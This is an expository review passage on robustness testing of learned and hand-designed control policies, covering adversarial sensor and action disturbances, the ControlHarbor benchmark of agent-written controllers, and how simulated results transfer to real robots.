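| Random noise | 0.819 | 0.763 | 0.873 | 0.930 |
| Shifted actions | 0.351 | 0.319 | 0.587 | 0.519 |
| More random actions | 0.381 | 0.304 | 0.468 | 0.436 |
| Lower predicted reward | 0.350 | 0.313 | 0.497 | 0.427 |
| Shifted internal state | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.597 | 0.571 |
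| Expectation gap | 0.421 | 0.382 | 0.651 | 0.656 |

On DMC, every chosen disturbance cut the area to about half its value under random noise, or less. R2-Dreamer had the best overall average on both collections and Dreamer-Pro the worst. Dreamer-Pro's lower undisturbed score explains only a small part of its low average, since random noise alone brought it down to 0.597 on DMC.

Zhang and colleagues also identified the most damaging target for each of the 80 combinations of agent and task. It was lowering the predicted reward in 32 cases, making actions more random in 28 and shifting actions in 12. The two targets specific to agents with a learned model were the most damaging in only four cases each, so this gives limited support to the conclusion that they are as important as the others. A tester who tried only shifting actions would still have missed the most damaging target in 68 of the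 80 cases.

Lowering the reward prediction does a lot of harm even though a trained Dreamer agent doesn't use that prediction when it acts. The damage probably comes through the agent's internal state, which both the prediction and the choice of action depend on.

Finding damaging disturbances did not always require knowing the weights of the agent being attacked. On one DMC task, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, disturbances computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE reduced the other three agents to an nAUC of about 0.23 or 0.24.

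### Early, frequent and sparse disturbances

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on four DMC tasks while disturbing only some of the images. The "chosen" columns average the five targets:

| Images disturbed | R2-Dreamer, random | R2-Dreamer, chosen | Dreamer-InfoNCE, random | Dreamer-InfoNCE, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.912 | 0.515 | 0.872 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.903 | 0.637 |
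| Second half | 0.936 | 0.782 | 0.926 | 0.765 |
| Every second image | 0.922 | 0.740 | 0.913 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth image | 0.954 | 0.934 | 0.953 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth image | 0.962 | 0.953 | 0.954 | 0.928 |

Disturbing every fourth image did little more damage than random noise, which suggests that a few correct images in between are enough for the agent to recover.

Early disturbances did more harm than late ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's memory, which can carry an early error forward. But an agent without memory would probably show the same pattern, because falling early loses more points than falling late.

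They also tested whether filtering the images helps, and measured

recovery = (filtered score − disturbed score) / (undisturbed score − disturbed score)

Recovery is the share of the lost score that a filter restores. If a disturbance lowers the score from 900 to 300 and a filter raises it to 500, the recovery is one third. JPEG compression and a median filter, which smooths out isolated pixels, recovered the most, but much of that benefit disappeared when the search for the worst disturbance took the filter into account. Adding random noise to the images recovered little in either case and sometimes lowered the score further. Filters helped most when the arm had to slide a plate and least on cart-pole balance, probably because they also blur the thin pole.

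The timing test used disturbances of size up to 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is 12% of the full range, so the largest disturbances may well have been visible.

### How a weak search flatters a policy

The return that a search finds is only an upper limit on the true worst case. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, published in November, show how much the choice of search can matter. They trained PPO and three variants designed to tolerate sensor errors, then disturbed every reading by up to 0.2. SA-PPO discourages large changes in the action when the readings shift slightly, ATLA-PPO trains against a learned adversary, and WocaR-PPO trains on an estimate of the worst-case return. These are the mean discounted returns on Half Cheetah:

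| Disturbance | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 421.5 | 349.4 | 345.7 | 331.4 |
| Random | 321.8 | 348.5 | 328.3 | 324.3 |
| Lowest predicted reward | 280.5 | 347.2 | 295.5 | 324.7 |
| Largest change in action | 117.1 | 342.5 | 164.5 | 303.2 |
| Trained adversary | 22.3 | 337.8 | 86.6 | 287.0 |

The four policies perform about equally well under random noise, but under the trained adversary PPO loses 95% of its return and SA-PPO loses 3%. A tester who used only the search for the lowest predicted reward would conclude that ATLA-PPO loses about 15%, when it can lose at least 75%. The same search was among the most damaging for the Dreamer agents, so a search that is strong against one kind of policy may be weak against another.

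Zhang and colleagues' nAUC averages results from a one-step search and a ten-step search for disturbances, and their overall average for each agent also includes results under random noise. Both choices make the agents look safer than they do under the worst disturbances found.

### Limits set by tolerated loss

Another weakness of a single limit for all readings is that, as with random noise, an error of the same size can be serious in one reading and negligible in another. Chen and colleagues added a constant error to one of the Hopper's readings at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle barely changed the PPO policy's score, from 3,548 to 3,584, but an error of 0.4 in how fast the torso was turning reduced the score to 415.

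Their proposal is to fix the loss that the tester is prepared to accept and work back to the size of the errors. Let rᵢ(s) be the limit for reading i when the body is in state s, and β the tolerated loss of discounted return. The aim is to

maximise: the average of r₁(s) + … + rₙ(s) over the states the policy visits

subject to: the worst-case loss is at most β

Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic task, because each choice of limits would need its own worst-case search. Chen and colleagues therefore approximate the loss from the slope and curvature of the policy's response near each state. This gives

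rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s)

Here gᵢ measures how quickly the expected quality of the action changes as reading i shifts, Mᵢ is an upper estimate of the curvature, and κ is a constant that grows with β. The limit is tighter where a small error does more harm.

With the tolerance β set to 20 on Half Cheetah, the four searches found maximum losses of 17.2, 4.2, 13.4 and 19.9 for the four algorithms. A uniform limit of 0.1 gave losses between 1.4 and 253.5. Elsewhere, the loss exceeded the tolerance in 11 of 48 tests on three tasks, and in the worst case it was 128 where the tolerance was 40.

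Discounting also makes the tolerance less meaningful to an operator. With the discount factor of 0.99, reward earned 300 steps into an episode counts for about 5% of its full value. SA-PPO on the Hopper stayed within a tolerance of 40, but its total reward per episode dropped from 3,203 to 1,198. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the average return per step instead.

### Disturbed motors and training against an adversary

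Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, disturbed the actions. Their strongest search relies on an estimate of future reward that assumes the disturbances will continue:

Q_adv(s, a) = reward + γ · average of [ min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy chooses there, and δ is the disturbance. The ordinary estimate leaves out the minimum, so it assumes that nothing will go wrong later.

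On the four-legged Ant, a standard TD3 policy scored 5,548 without disturbances and 5,447 with random ones. When every motor received the largest allowed error with a random sign, the policy scored 4,656. A search with the ordinary estimate lowered the score to 3,435, and a search with Q_adv lowered it to 719. The size of the errors therefore explains only a small part of the damage, and most of it comes from how the errors combine over time.

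They then used Q_adv in training. Their method, OA-TD3, maximises a weighted sum of the ordinary estimate and the worst-case one, with roughly equal weights. They compared it with TD3 trained under random noise and with earlier methods that train a policy alongside an adversary:

| | Ant, undisturbed | Ant, worst found | Half Cheetah, undisturbed | Half Cheetah, worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
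| TD3 | 5,548 | 719 | 9,745 | 2,941 |
| TD3 with random noise | 5,330 | 2,130 | 11,167 | 2,902 |
| Trained alongside an adversary | 705 | 56 | 1,461 | 676 |
| OA-TD3 | 6,228 | 2,853 | 12,088 | 3,228 |

The earlier adversarial methods lost most of their normal performance on Ant and Half Cheetah and were no more robust. OA-TD3 avoided that loss, but worst-case disturbances could still reduce its return by 54% on Ant and 73% on Half Cheetah. On Half Cheetah, its worst result was only about 10% better than that of ordinary TD3. The test also uses the same kind of search as the training, so a different search might find worse disturbances.

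An adversary that is too strong can prevent learning, because a policy that never earns reward has nothing to learn from. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, ran into this problem in a cooking game, where the disturbance is an unusual arrangement of objects at the start. They first taught the agent to act in the altered kitchens much as it had in the normal one, then continued with reinforcement learning. This made the agent considerably more robust and sometimes improved its performance in the normal kitchen too.

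Training covers only the disturbances that the designer thought of. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* criticises earlier adversarial training for this reason and proposes a version of SAC that is more robust to several kinds of change, including friction and body mass. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* used a benchmark's built-in tools to inject faults, and found that algorithms designed for robustness did no better than other modern ones. Training for robustness may help mainly against disturbances chosen for the particular policy, as it did for PPO's variants on Half Cheetah.

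### Could the worst case ever happen?

According to an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, an adversary can rarely alter a policy's sensor readings directly. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that many searches are too slow to keep up with a running policy, or need to reset the world and try again. These are good reasons not to treat the results as a forecast of sabotage, but they matter less to an engineer who tests a policy in simulation, has its weights and can pause the simulation whenever necessary.

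Tekgul and colleagues also found that a single fixed pattern, computed in advance rather than recalculated at every step, was enough to ruin policies for three Atari games, and they report similar effects on two MuJoCo tasks. For a robot, a fixed pattern of errors resembles the errors from badly calibrated sensors, which can occur without an adversary.

A worst-case search also doesn't measure how often harmful disturbances occur. If each of the humanoid's 67 readings had an independent error with a random sign, the chance of one exact pattern of signs at a given step would be about 1 in 150 billion billion. But many other patterns might do nearly as much harm, and real errors are often correlated, so the true risk could be far higher. An operator who needs a failure probability has to state how likely each disturbance is.

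If a policy stays upright under the worst disturbance within the limit, it stays upright under all the others, so nobody needs to estimate how likely each one is. A search can prove that a policy is vulnerable by finding one disturbance that makes it fall, but a search that finds none may have been too weak. A guarantee requires a mathematical proof, and Chen and colleagues note that one family of proofs applies to a smoothed version of the policy rather than to the original.

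Restricting the search to plausible changes makes its results easier to act on. Wang and Liu allow only arrangements that someone could reach from the normal kitchen, such as an onion left on an empty counter, and they count the changes instead of measuring a distance between readings. For a walking robot, the equivalent might be a list of known sensor faults and floor conditions, though the search would then miss any fault not on the list.

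## Do designed controllers hold up better than learned ones?

An engineer can also write a controller by hand, based on the mechanics of the machine. Another engineer can then read what each part does, which is rarely possible with a neural network's weights. Hand-written controllers may plausibly cope better than learned ones when conditions change, but researchers have seldom tested both on the same tasks under the same changes.

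### Simple policies with high returns

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, showed that the MuJoCo tasks in Gym don't require a neural network. Their policies were linear:

action = M × observation

M is a table of numbers with one entry for each pair of motor and reading. On the harder tasks they first rescaled the readings, so that each had a similar spread. They found M by random search:

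1. Choose a random change δ to the entries of M.
2. Run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number.
3. Do this for many different changes, then move M towards the ones that raised the return, in proportion to the difference between the two episodes.

The best linear policy for the humanoid had a mean return of 11,600, the highest that Mania and colleagues knew of. On Half Cheetah, however, random search reached only 5,024, while SAC reached about 11,500 after ten million steps. Random search was also unreliable. Over 100 training runs per task, it succeeded about 70% of the time on most tasks but only 20% of the time on the two-legged walker, and some of the humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

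A controller could get a high return without walking. Gym's humanoid earns 5 points per step for staying up, so one that stands still for 1,000 steps collects nearly 5,000. The search kept finding policies that stood still until Mania and colleagues removed this bonus during training. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. A language model wrote the controller's formulas, and random search fitted the numbers. The resulting hopper scored 1,155 but moved only 1.46 metres in 1,000 steps.

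Mania and colleagues measured returns and did not change the physics, so their results left open whether simple policies are also robust.

### Grading by requirements

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own. The agents had one hour to write a controller as a single Python file, without neural networks or gradient-based learning. The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 simulated systems, including Gymnasium's hopper, walker and humanoid. Three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) worked on the tasks in 330 sessions.

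A controller does not earn points for each step. It has to meet a named requirement, and for the legged robots these form a ladder:

- "alive": don't fall
- "forward": don't fall, and cover at least 3 metres
- "brisk": the same with 8 metres for the humanoid and 10 for the hopper
- "fast": the same with 15 metres for the humanoid, 18 for the hopper and 20 for the walker

Wei and colleagues then run the controller on 40 seeds that the agent has never seen, each of which fixes a starting state and the noise. The controller passes if

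share of seeds on which it meets the requirement ≥ 0.9, under every listed condition

Some tasks test the controller only in the normal simulator. Others add perturbations, and the controller has to reach 90% under each one separately, so doing well under strong gravity can't make up for falls on a slippery floor. Some tasks also require the controller's return on the normal body to be at least 90% of a learned policy's.

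This rule detects failures that a mean return would hide, but only if they are common. A humanoid that falls in one of every 20 episodes on average has a 95% chance of passing under any one condition. A controller that just passes, with 36 successes out of 40, could have a true failure probability of up to 21% at 95% confidence. Even if all 40 episodes succeed, the upper limit is still 7.2% by the zero-failure bound.

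### Fast walkers that fall

Wei and colleagues took publicly available policies trained with TD3 for the hopper and the walker, and tested them with a 20% heavier torso, 30% less friction, 20% weaker motors and 10% stronger gravity.

The hopper policy had a return of 3,532 and covered 20.3 metres on the normal body. Under the four perturbations, it stayed up in 62%, 0%, 0% and 100% of the trials, which could not be predicted from its return. Designed controllers passed the same four perturbations in six of nine sessions, but they only had to cover 3 metres, and the best of them had a return of 2,145.

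When the agents had to match the learned policies' speed and return on the normal body, one of nine sessions succeeded on the hopper and three of nine on the walker. Most of the successful controllers were linear policies much like those of 2018, with a clock added to time the steps. The agents had found the numbers by random search or a similar method. Wei and colleagues ran these controllers again on 16 seeds per perturbation and recorded how often they stayed up and moved forward:

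| Walker controller | Return | Heavier torso | Less friction | Weaker motors | Stronger gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, found by search | 5,265 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, found by search | 4,477 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIMBICON, written for speed | 4,429 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.00 |
| SIMBICON, earlier reference design | 3,254 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

SIMBICON, a textbook method from 2007, steps through a short cycle of target poses and places the swinging foot further out when the body leans or moves faster. The version in the last row is the best controller that Wei and colleagues had before the test sessions.

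The walker's reward is roughly 1 point per step plus its speed in metres per second, so the first controller moved at about 4.3 metres per second and the last at about 2.3. The last one's robustness probably comes partly from its lower speed. But speed can't explain everything, because the learned walker, with a return of 4,701, was faster than the second linear policy and much more robust. The only failure Wei and colleagues report for it is falling when its motors are weaker. A short, readable program can therefore be more fragile than a neural network.

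### The humanoid

For the humanoid, Wei and colleagues trained their own SAC policy, which had a return of 5,579. It met the "brisk" requirement on the normal body, but with weaker motors it met even the "forward" requirement in only 25 of 40 trials. They also trained two versions with domain randomisation, one with varied physics and pushes, and the other with all of that plus sensor noise and a delay.

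The first of these passed the perturbation test at walking pace but not at "brisk" speed, where its success rates ranged from 0.58 to 0.95. Two of nine agent sessions passed at "brisk" speed under five perturbations. Both sessions used SIMBICON, and their controllers had returns of 6,027 and 5,624.

However, this test included only perturbations that the plain SAC policy already survived at least 90% of the time, so that policy passed automatically. The test shows an advantage over SAC with domain randomisation, but not over plain SAC. The later runs on 16 seeds provide better evidence. With weaker motors, the two designed controllers stayed up on 15 and 16 of those seeds. The minimum return of 5,020 also added little, since a humanoid earns almost that much by standing still.

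With pushes of 100 newtons the outcome was the opposite:

| Successes out of 40 | Pushes of 100 N |
|---|---|
| SAC | 24 |
| SAC trained with varied physics, pushes, noise and delay | 38 |
| Best controller from the agent sessions on this task | 27 |

All nine agent sessions failed this task, even though the instructions listed the pushes. Their best controller did only slightly better than a SAC policy trained without pushes.

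When Wei and colleagues combined the pushes with changed physics, noise and delay, neither the designed nor the learned controllers passed. The best of the designed controllers withstood the pushes on 97% of the seeds but succeeded in only 33 of 40 trials with noise and delay. The broadly trained SAC policy failed only one condition, in which it succeeded 35 times and needed 36. It also fell one trial short on another test, with noise and delay but no pushes, which three of nine agent sessions passed.

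### Five seeds and forty

The agents could test their controllers on five visible seeds before the hour ended. Of the 330 sessions, 115 failed, and in 42 of those the controller had passed its last test on the visible seeds. With only five seeds, a controller must succeed on all five to reach a 90% success rate, and one that succeeds in 80% of episodes will do that about a third of the time.

The agents also revised their programs repeatedly. An agent that stops as soon as a controller succeeds on all five seeds will sometimes stop at one that succeeded by luck, and this becomes more likely the more versions it tries.

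In 57 of the failed sessions, the controller met the requirement on fewer than half of the 40 seeds, so many of these failures were not close. Another 20 controllers succeeded on the normal body but failed under one perturbation, and only five failed solely because their return was too low.

### How even was the contest?

Wei and colleagues ran three sessions per model and task, which they say gives counts rather than rates. If a model fails all three, its true chance of passing could still be as high as 63%. For the nine sessions with 100-newton pushes, the upper limit is 28% if the three models are equally good. All three models come from the same company, so other models might do better or worse.

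The learned policies had even fewer attempts. Each was a single checkpoint from a single training run, and earlier sections showed that training runs of one algorithm can differ greatly. On the humanoid at "brisk" speed, seven of nine agent sessions failed too. A fairer comparison would train nine SAC policies with domain randomisation and count how many pass.

The hour may also have been too short for the agents. On the humanoid's "fast" task, two of ten sessions passed when they started from an empty controller, compared with seven of nine that started from one that already met the "brisk" requirement. Starting from a better controller might also help with the 100-newton pushes, which one controller written for the combined test already withstood.

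### Classical controllers on the cart-pole

Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, built a test suite for comparing controllers from control engineering with learned ones. It has a cart-pole and two simplified drones, and it can add noise, pushes and changes to mass or length. Its simplest classical controller is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR):

force = −K × (state − target state)

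This is also a linear policy, but an engineer calculates the gains K from a model of the machine instead of searching for them. The calculation minimises the sum of squared errors and squared effort, assuming the machine behaves linearly.

On the cart-pole, changing the pole length affected LQR less than it did PPO. Yuan and colleagues suggest that even an inexact model helps a controller generalise to similar machines. With noise on the motor command, LQR was at least as robust as PPO. The robustness of the learned policies depended on how they were trained. Training with varied pole lengths helped PPO when the length changed, while training against an adversary that disturbed the motor helped with motor noise but less with pole length.

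Training against an adversary doesn't guarantee robustness either. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, compared four learning algorithms on the same cart-pole. Plain PPO often did better than the two algorithms that train against adversaries, especially when a disturbance began suddenly and then persisted. Her score was an average per step, so in some tests SAC scored higher than its rivals only because it failed early. In those tests, SAC would have failed a requirement such as "keep the pole up for 250 steps".

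### Which ranking changes under noise?

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, compared four learning algorithms with LQI, a version of LQR that also reacts to accumulated past error. All five controllers optimised the same cost. These are the results for steering a simulated underwater vehicle, where lower is better:

| | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
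|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, undisturbed | 15.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Squared error, with noise and a disturbance | 15.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Control effort, undisturbed | 11.0 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Control effort, with noise and a disturbance | 13.2 | 15.3 | 20.0 | 14.6 | 25.3 |

Agyei and colleagues ran a similar test with two masses joined by a spring, and they describe a dramatic shift in the rankings once they added noise. The five controllers kept the same order for squared error in both tests, but the order for control effort changed. On the underwater vehicle, LQI went from using the most effort to using the least, while TD-MPC2 went from the least to the most. Tracking error alone would not have shown how hard the learned controllers were working the rudder.

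The two-mass system also shows that which controller holds up better depends on the type of change. Agyei and colleagues calculated how far the strength of the control signal could grow before the system became unstable. It could grow about 11-fold with LQI, but only by 18% to 39% with the learned controllers. However, TD3, a learned controller, tolerated a longer delay than LQI, at 0.52 seconds compared with 0.17.

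### Changes that nobody prepared for

The way researchers set up a comparison can also favour one controller. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) examined earlier studies in which learned controllers flew drones along a path more accurately than a classical "geometric" controller. In several of these studies, engineers had tuned the classical controller by hand, often with the drone hovering, and had not given it full information about the path ahead. When Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, practice flights and information about the path, most of the gap disappeared. On an ordinary drone, the learned controller scored 14.2 out of a maximum of 15 and the geometric one 13.4. On a drone with a fixed arm, they scored 13.6 and 13.8 respectively.

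They then made the simulated motors more realistic, with a response time and a limit on thrust:

| Average reward with realistic motors | Learned | Geometric |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared with idealised motors | 2.9 | 12.7 |
| Prepared with realistic motors | 13.1 | 12.6 |

When trained with such motors, the learned controller did slightly better than the geometric one, but without that training it was nearly useless. The geometric controller scored about the same in both cases. The design method clearly mattered here, because neither controller in the first row had been prepared for the change.

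But an unexpected change can make the classical controller fail instead. Agyei and colleagues gave the underwater vehicle a larger turn to make, limited how far and how fast its rudder could move, and added dynamics that were missing from the model. LQI oscillated more and more widely, while all four learned controllers settled, although none had been trained for these conditions. LQI kept accumulating error while the rudder was at its limit, a problem called windup. This LQI controller included none of the standard remedies for windup.

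*MOBIUS* (2025) gives another counterexample, from a two-legged robot whose asymmetric body is hard to model. In tests where a brief push changed the robot's speed while it stood, a controller that planned with a model failed when the change was about 0.05 metres per second, while the learned policy stayed stable for changes of up to 0.25 metres per second.

### Method or requirement?

The clearest way to separate the two is to keep the method fixed and change the requirement. ControlHarbor comes close to this with the SIMBICON humanoids, which are rated here on the same 16 seeds per perturbation:

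| What the humanoid had to do | Return | Heavier torso | Less friction | Weaker motors | Stronger gravity | 75 N push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover 15 metres on the normal body | 6,315 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cover 8 metres under five perturbations | 6,027 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cover 8 metres under five perturbations | 5,624 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three controllers use the same textbook method, yet the first is as fragile as any learned policy in the benchmark. The agent that wrote it had no reason to give up speed for robustness, because its task did not reward robustness. The comparison is imperfect because the first humanoid also had to walk almost twice as far in the same time. But the results from *safe-control-gym* fit the same explanation, because the learned policies there also performed best under the disturbances they had trained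 on.

For changes that a tester lists in advance, the stated requirement therefore explains more of the differences than the design method does. The method still affects which requirements a controller can meet. SAC with domain randomisation failed every hopper test even after two million steps, while on the humanoid task with 100-newton pushes, the broadly trained SAC policy passed and all nine agent sessions failed. For changes that nobody listed, the method can determine whether a controller succeeds, but the results for the drone, the underwater vehicle and the two-legged robot show that neither kind of controller is reliably safer.

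## How much does a result in simulation say about a real machine?

Almost every test described so far took place in a simulator. An engineer who says that such a result "transfers" to a robot could mean any of three things:

- The simulated score predicts the real one, so a policy that falls in 1% of simulated episodes also falls in about 1% of real ones.
- The order of the policies carries over, so the best policy in simulation is also the best on the robot.
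- The failures match, so a policy that trips over its own feet in simulation does the same in reality.

The order can carry over even when the scores and the failures don't. Here are five invented policies:

| Policy | Falls in simulation | Falls on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% |
| B | 0.2% | 3% |
| C | 0.5% | 5% |
| D | 1% | 9% |
| E | 4% | 12% |

The policies rank in the same order in both columns, and the linear correlation is 0.89. But an operator who accepts falls in up to 1% of episodes would approve A, B, C and D on the simulated results, and all four exceed that limit on the robot. The operator can't correct for this by multiplying the simulated rates by a single factor, because A falls 20 times as often on the robot as in simulation and E only three times as often. The table also doesn't show how the policies fall. For example, A might trip in simulation and slip on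 the robot.

Researchers usually measure agreement in order with Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. A high value means little when n is small. Five policies in random order reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and three policies match perfectly one time in six.

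### The nearest thing to a DMC task

No published study seems to have run DMC policies both in the suite and on matching hardware. For most tasks this comparison would be impossible, because nobody has built the cheetah or the humanoid that DMC simulates. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard Gymnasium and MuJoCo tasks as idealised, and adds that robustness suites such as the Real-World RL Suite only simulate some of the difficulties of real tasks.

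A robotics competition comes closest. Wiebe, Turcato and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Athletic Intelligence*, report on four learned controllers that had to swing up a real double pendulum and balance it while random pushes disturbed both joints. With a motor only at the elbow, the machine is an acrobot, which DMC also includes. With a motor only at the shoulder, it is a pendubot. Each controller had ten real trials per machine:

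| | Acrobot, simulated score | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated score | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 1/10 | 0.68 | 7/10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 8/10 | 0.66 | 10/10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0/10 | 0.60 | 2/10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 10/10 | 0.48 | 10/10 |

The rank correlation between the simulated and real scores is −0.4 for the acrobot and 0 for the pendubot. MC-PILCO also ranked last for both machines in simulated robustness tests with altered masses, noise and delays.

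However, the teams could adjust their controllers between the simulated and real rounds. MC-PILCO's developers trained it on data from the real acrobot, while EvolSAC's developers could not attend and did no final tuning. The results therefore compare methods rather than identical policies. They suggest that a little real data can matter more than a good simulated score.

### Thirteen versions of one humanoid policy

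Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, studied how to choose among saved versions of a policy without altering them. The reward still fluctuates after training levels off, any of the saved versions could go on the robot, and engineers usually choose one by trial and error. Khor and Weng trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid in the Isaac Gym simulator, then tested 13 saved versions in MuJoCo and on the robot while it stepped in place. They collected data until each mean reward was precise enough, rather than running a fixed number of trials.

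The training reward had a negative rank correlation with the order on the real machine. The MuJoCo reward did slightly better, but its correlation and that of a test against a trained adversary were both below 0.25. One likely reason is that all 13 versions came from late in training and may have differed little. A simulator that fails to rank 13 similar policies could still distinguish a good policy from a very bad one.

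For five other versions, the real robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees, while the simulator applied forces of up to 20 newtons to the simulated robot's ankles and feet. When Khor and Weng scored the versions with nearly the full training reward, the rankings in simulation and on the real robot matched exactly. When they counted only how upright and steady the torso was, the rank correlation dropped to −0.3. Whether the simulated ranking held on the real robot therefore depended on what they scored, even with the same policies and the same robot.

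Khor and Weng propose a more cautious score, which gives extra weight to the worst simulated states, up to a set limit. This raised the rank correlation to as much as 0.55 for the 13 versions and 0.9 for the five. But those are the best results from several limits, and an engineer without real data wouldn't know which limit to choose. Their proof that the cautious score never ranks policies less reliably assumes that the reweighting reduces the variance of the reward, which isn't always true. If 90% of states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the variance is 0.09. Shifting weight to the worst states until those with a reward of 1 carry only 80% of the weight raises the variance to 0.16.

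Policies that differ more are easier to rank. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) scored controllers for the four-legged Go2 on a range of simulated terrains, then tested them on the robot:

| | Simulated score | Sideways pulls survived | Stair steps, out of 85 | 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own controller | 0.67 | 18/20 | 85 | 17/20 |
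| CTS | 0.58 | 11/20 | 18 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.54 | 8/20 | 24 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.51 | 7/20 | 12 | 0/20 |

The controllers ranked in the same order on the pulls as in simulation, but two swapped places on the stairs. With 20 trials each, the differences between 11, 8 and 7 could easily be due to chance. The simulated scores did not indicate that three of the four controllers would fail at the obstacle every time.

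The study also compared how one policy that had transferred badly behaved on the robot and in two simulators. MuJoCo matched the robot more closely than Isaac Gym, where the policy had trained. A policy can learn to exploit the errors of its training simulator, so a second simulator is probably a fairer test.

### Robot arms

Many of the recent comparisons use robot arms that work from camera images. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods on 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones, with 180 real trials per method. The rank correlation between the methods' average scores in the two settings was 0.58. The method π0.5 ranked first in both, but InternVLA-A1 ranked eighth in simulation and second on the real robots. This is only a loose check on transfer, because the real tasks were designed to differ from the simulated ones and Chen and colleagues trained the methods separately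 for the real robots.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) matched the tasks. It compared five policies on nine tasks in three simulated benchmarks and on a real arm, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The rank correlation with the real order depended on the benchmark and on what the researchers changed:

| | Images | Layout | Instructions | Objects |
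|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Each real success rate is based on about 45 trials, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from chance variation in the real tests rather than from the simulators.

The study also measured which changes reduced performance the most. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by new layouts. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena new layouts reduced performance far more than unfamiliar objects did. This comparison comes closer than the others to testing whether failures in simulation match those on the real arm, but it shows only which changes cause failures, not how the arm fails.

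Training the policies a little more in REALM, with ten demonstrations per task, raised REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. But with 20 demonstrations, REALM reproduced the real pattern of weaknesses less well than with none. The researchers needed the real results to find out how many demonstrations to use.

A high correlation can also be misleading when it pools several tasks. Suppose two policies succeed in 90% and 80% of real trials on an easy task, and in 20% and 10% on a hard one. If their success rates in simulation are 80% and 90% on the easy task and 10% and 20% on the hard one, the simulator reverses their order on both tasks. The linear correlation over all four pairs is still 0.96, because both policies do much better on the easy task in simulation and in reality. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because four methods per task give unstable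 rank correlations. It therefore also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures ordering mistakes within each task and gives them more weight when the real gap is large. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a linear correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks, and reports that the rankings held as well.

Several simulators ranked policies correctly but got their success rates wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), three types of policy succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points less often in simulation than on the robot, with one exception. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model as the simulator for eight policies and 80 combinations of scene and instruction. It ranked the policies accurately but also underestimated their success. Some checks are much smaller, such as the one in *RobotArena ∞* (2025), which compared three policies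 on a single task. Two succeeded both in simulation and on the robot, and one failed in both.

### Where the errors come from

Contact is difficult to simulate because small errors in friction or stiffness change the moment at which a foot slips. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) compares the simulated and measured forces under one foot of a four-legged robot as its body rocks. Flexible objects add to the difficulty. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), success in a standard simulator correlated with real success at 0.65 for pushing a block, but only 0.24 for routing a rope.

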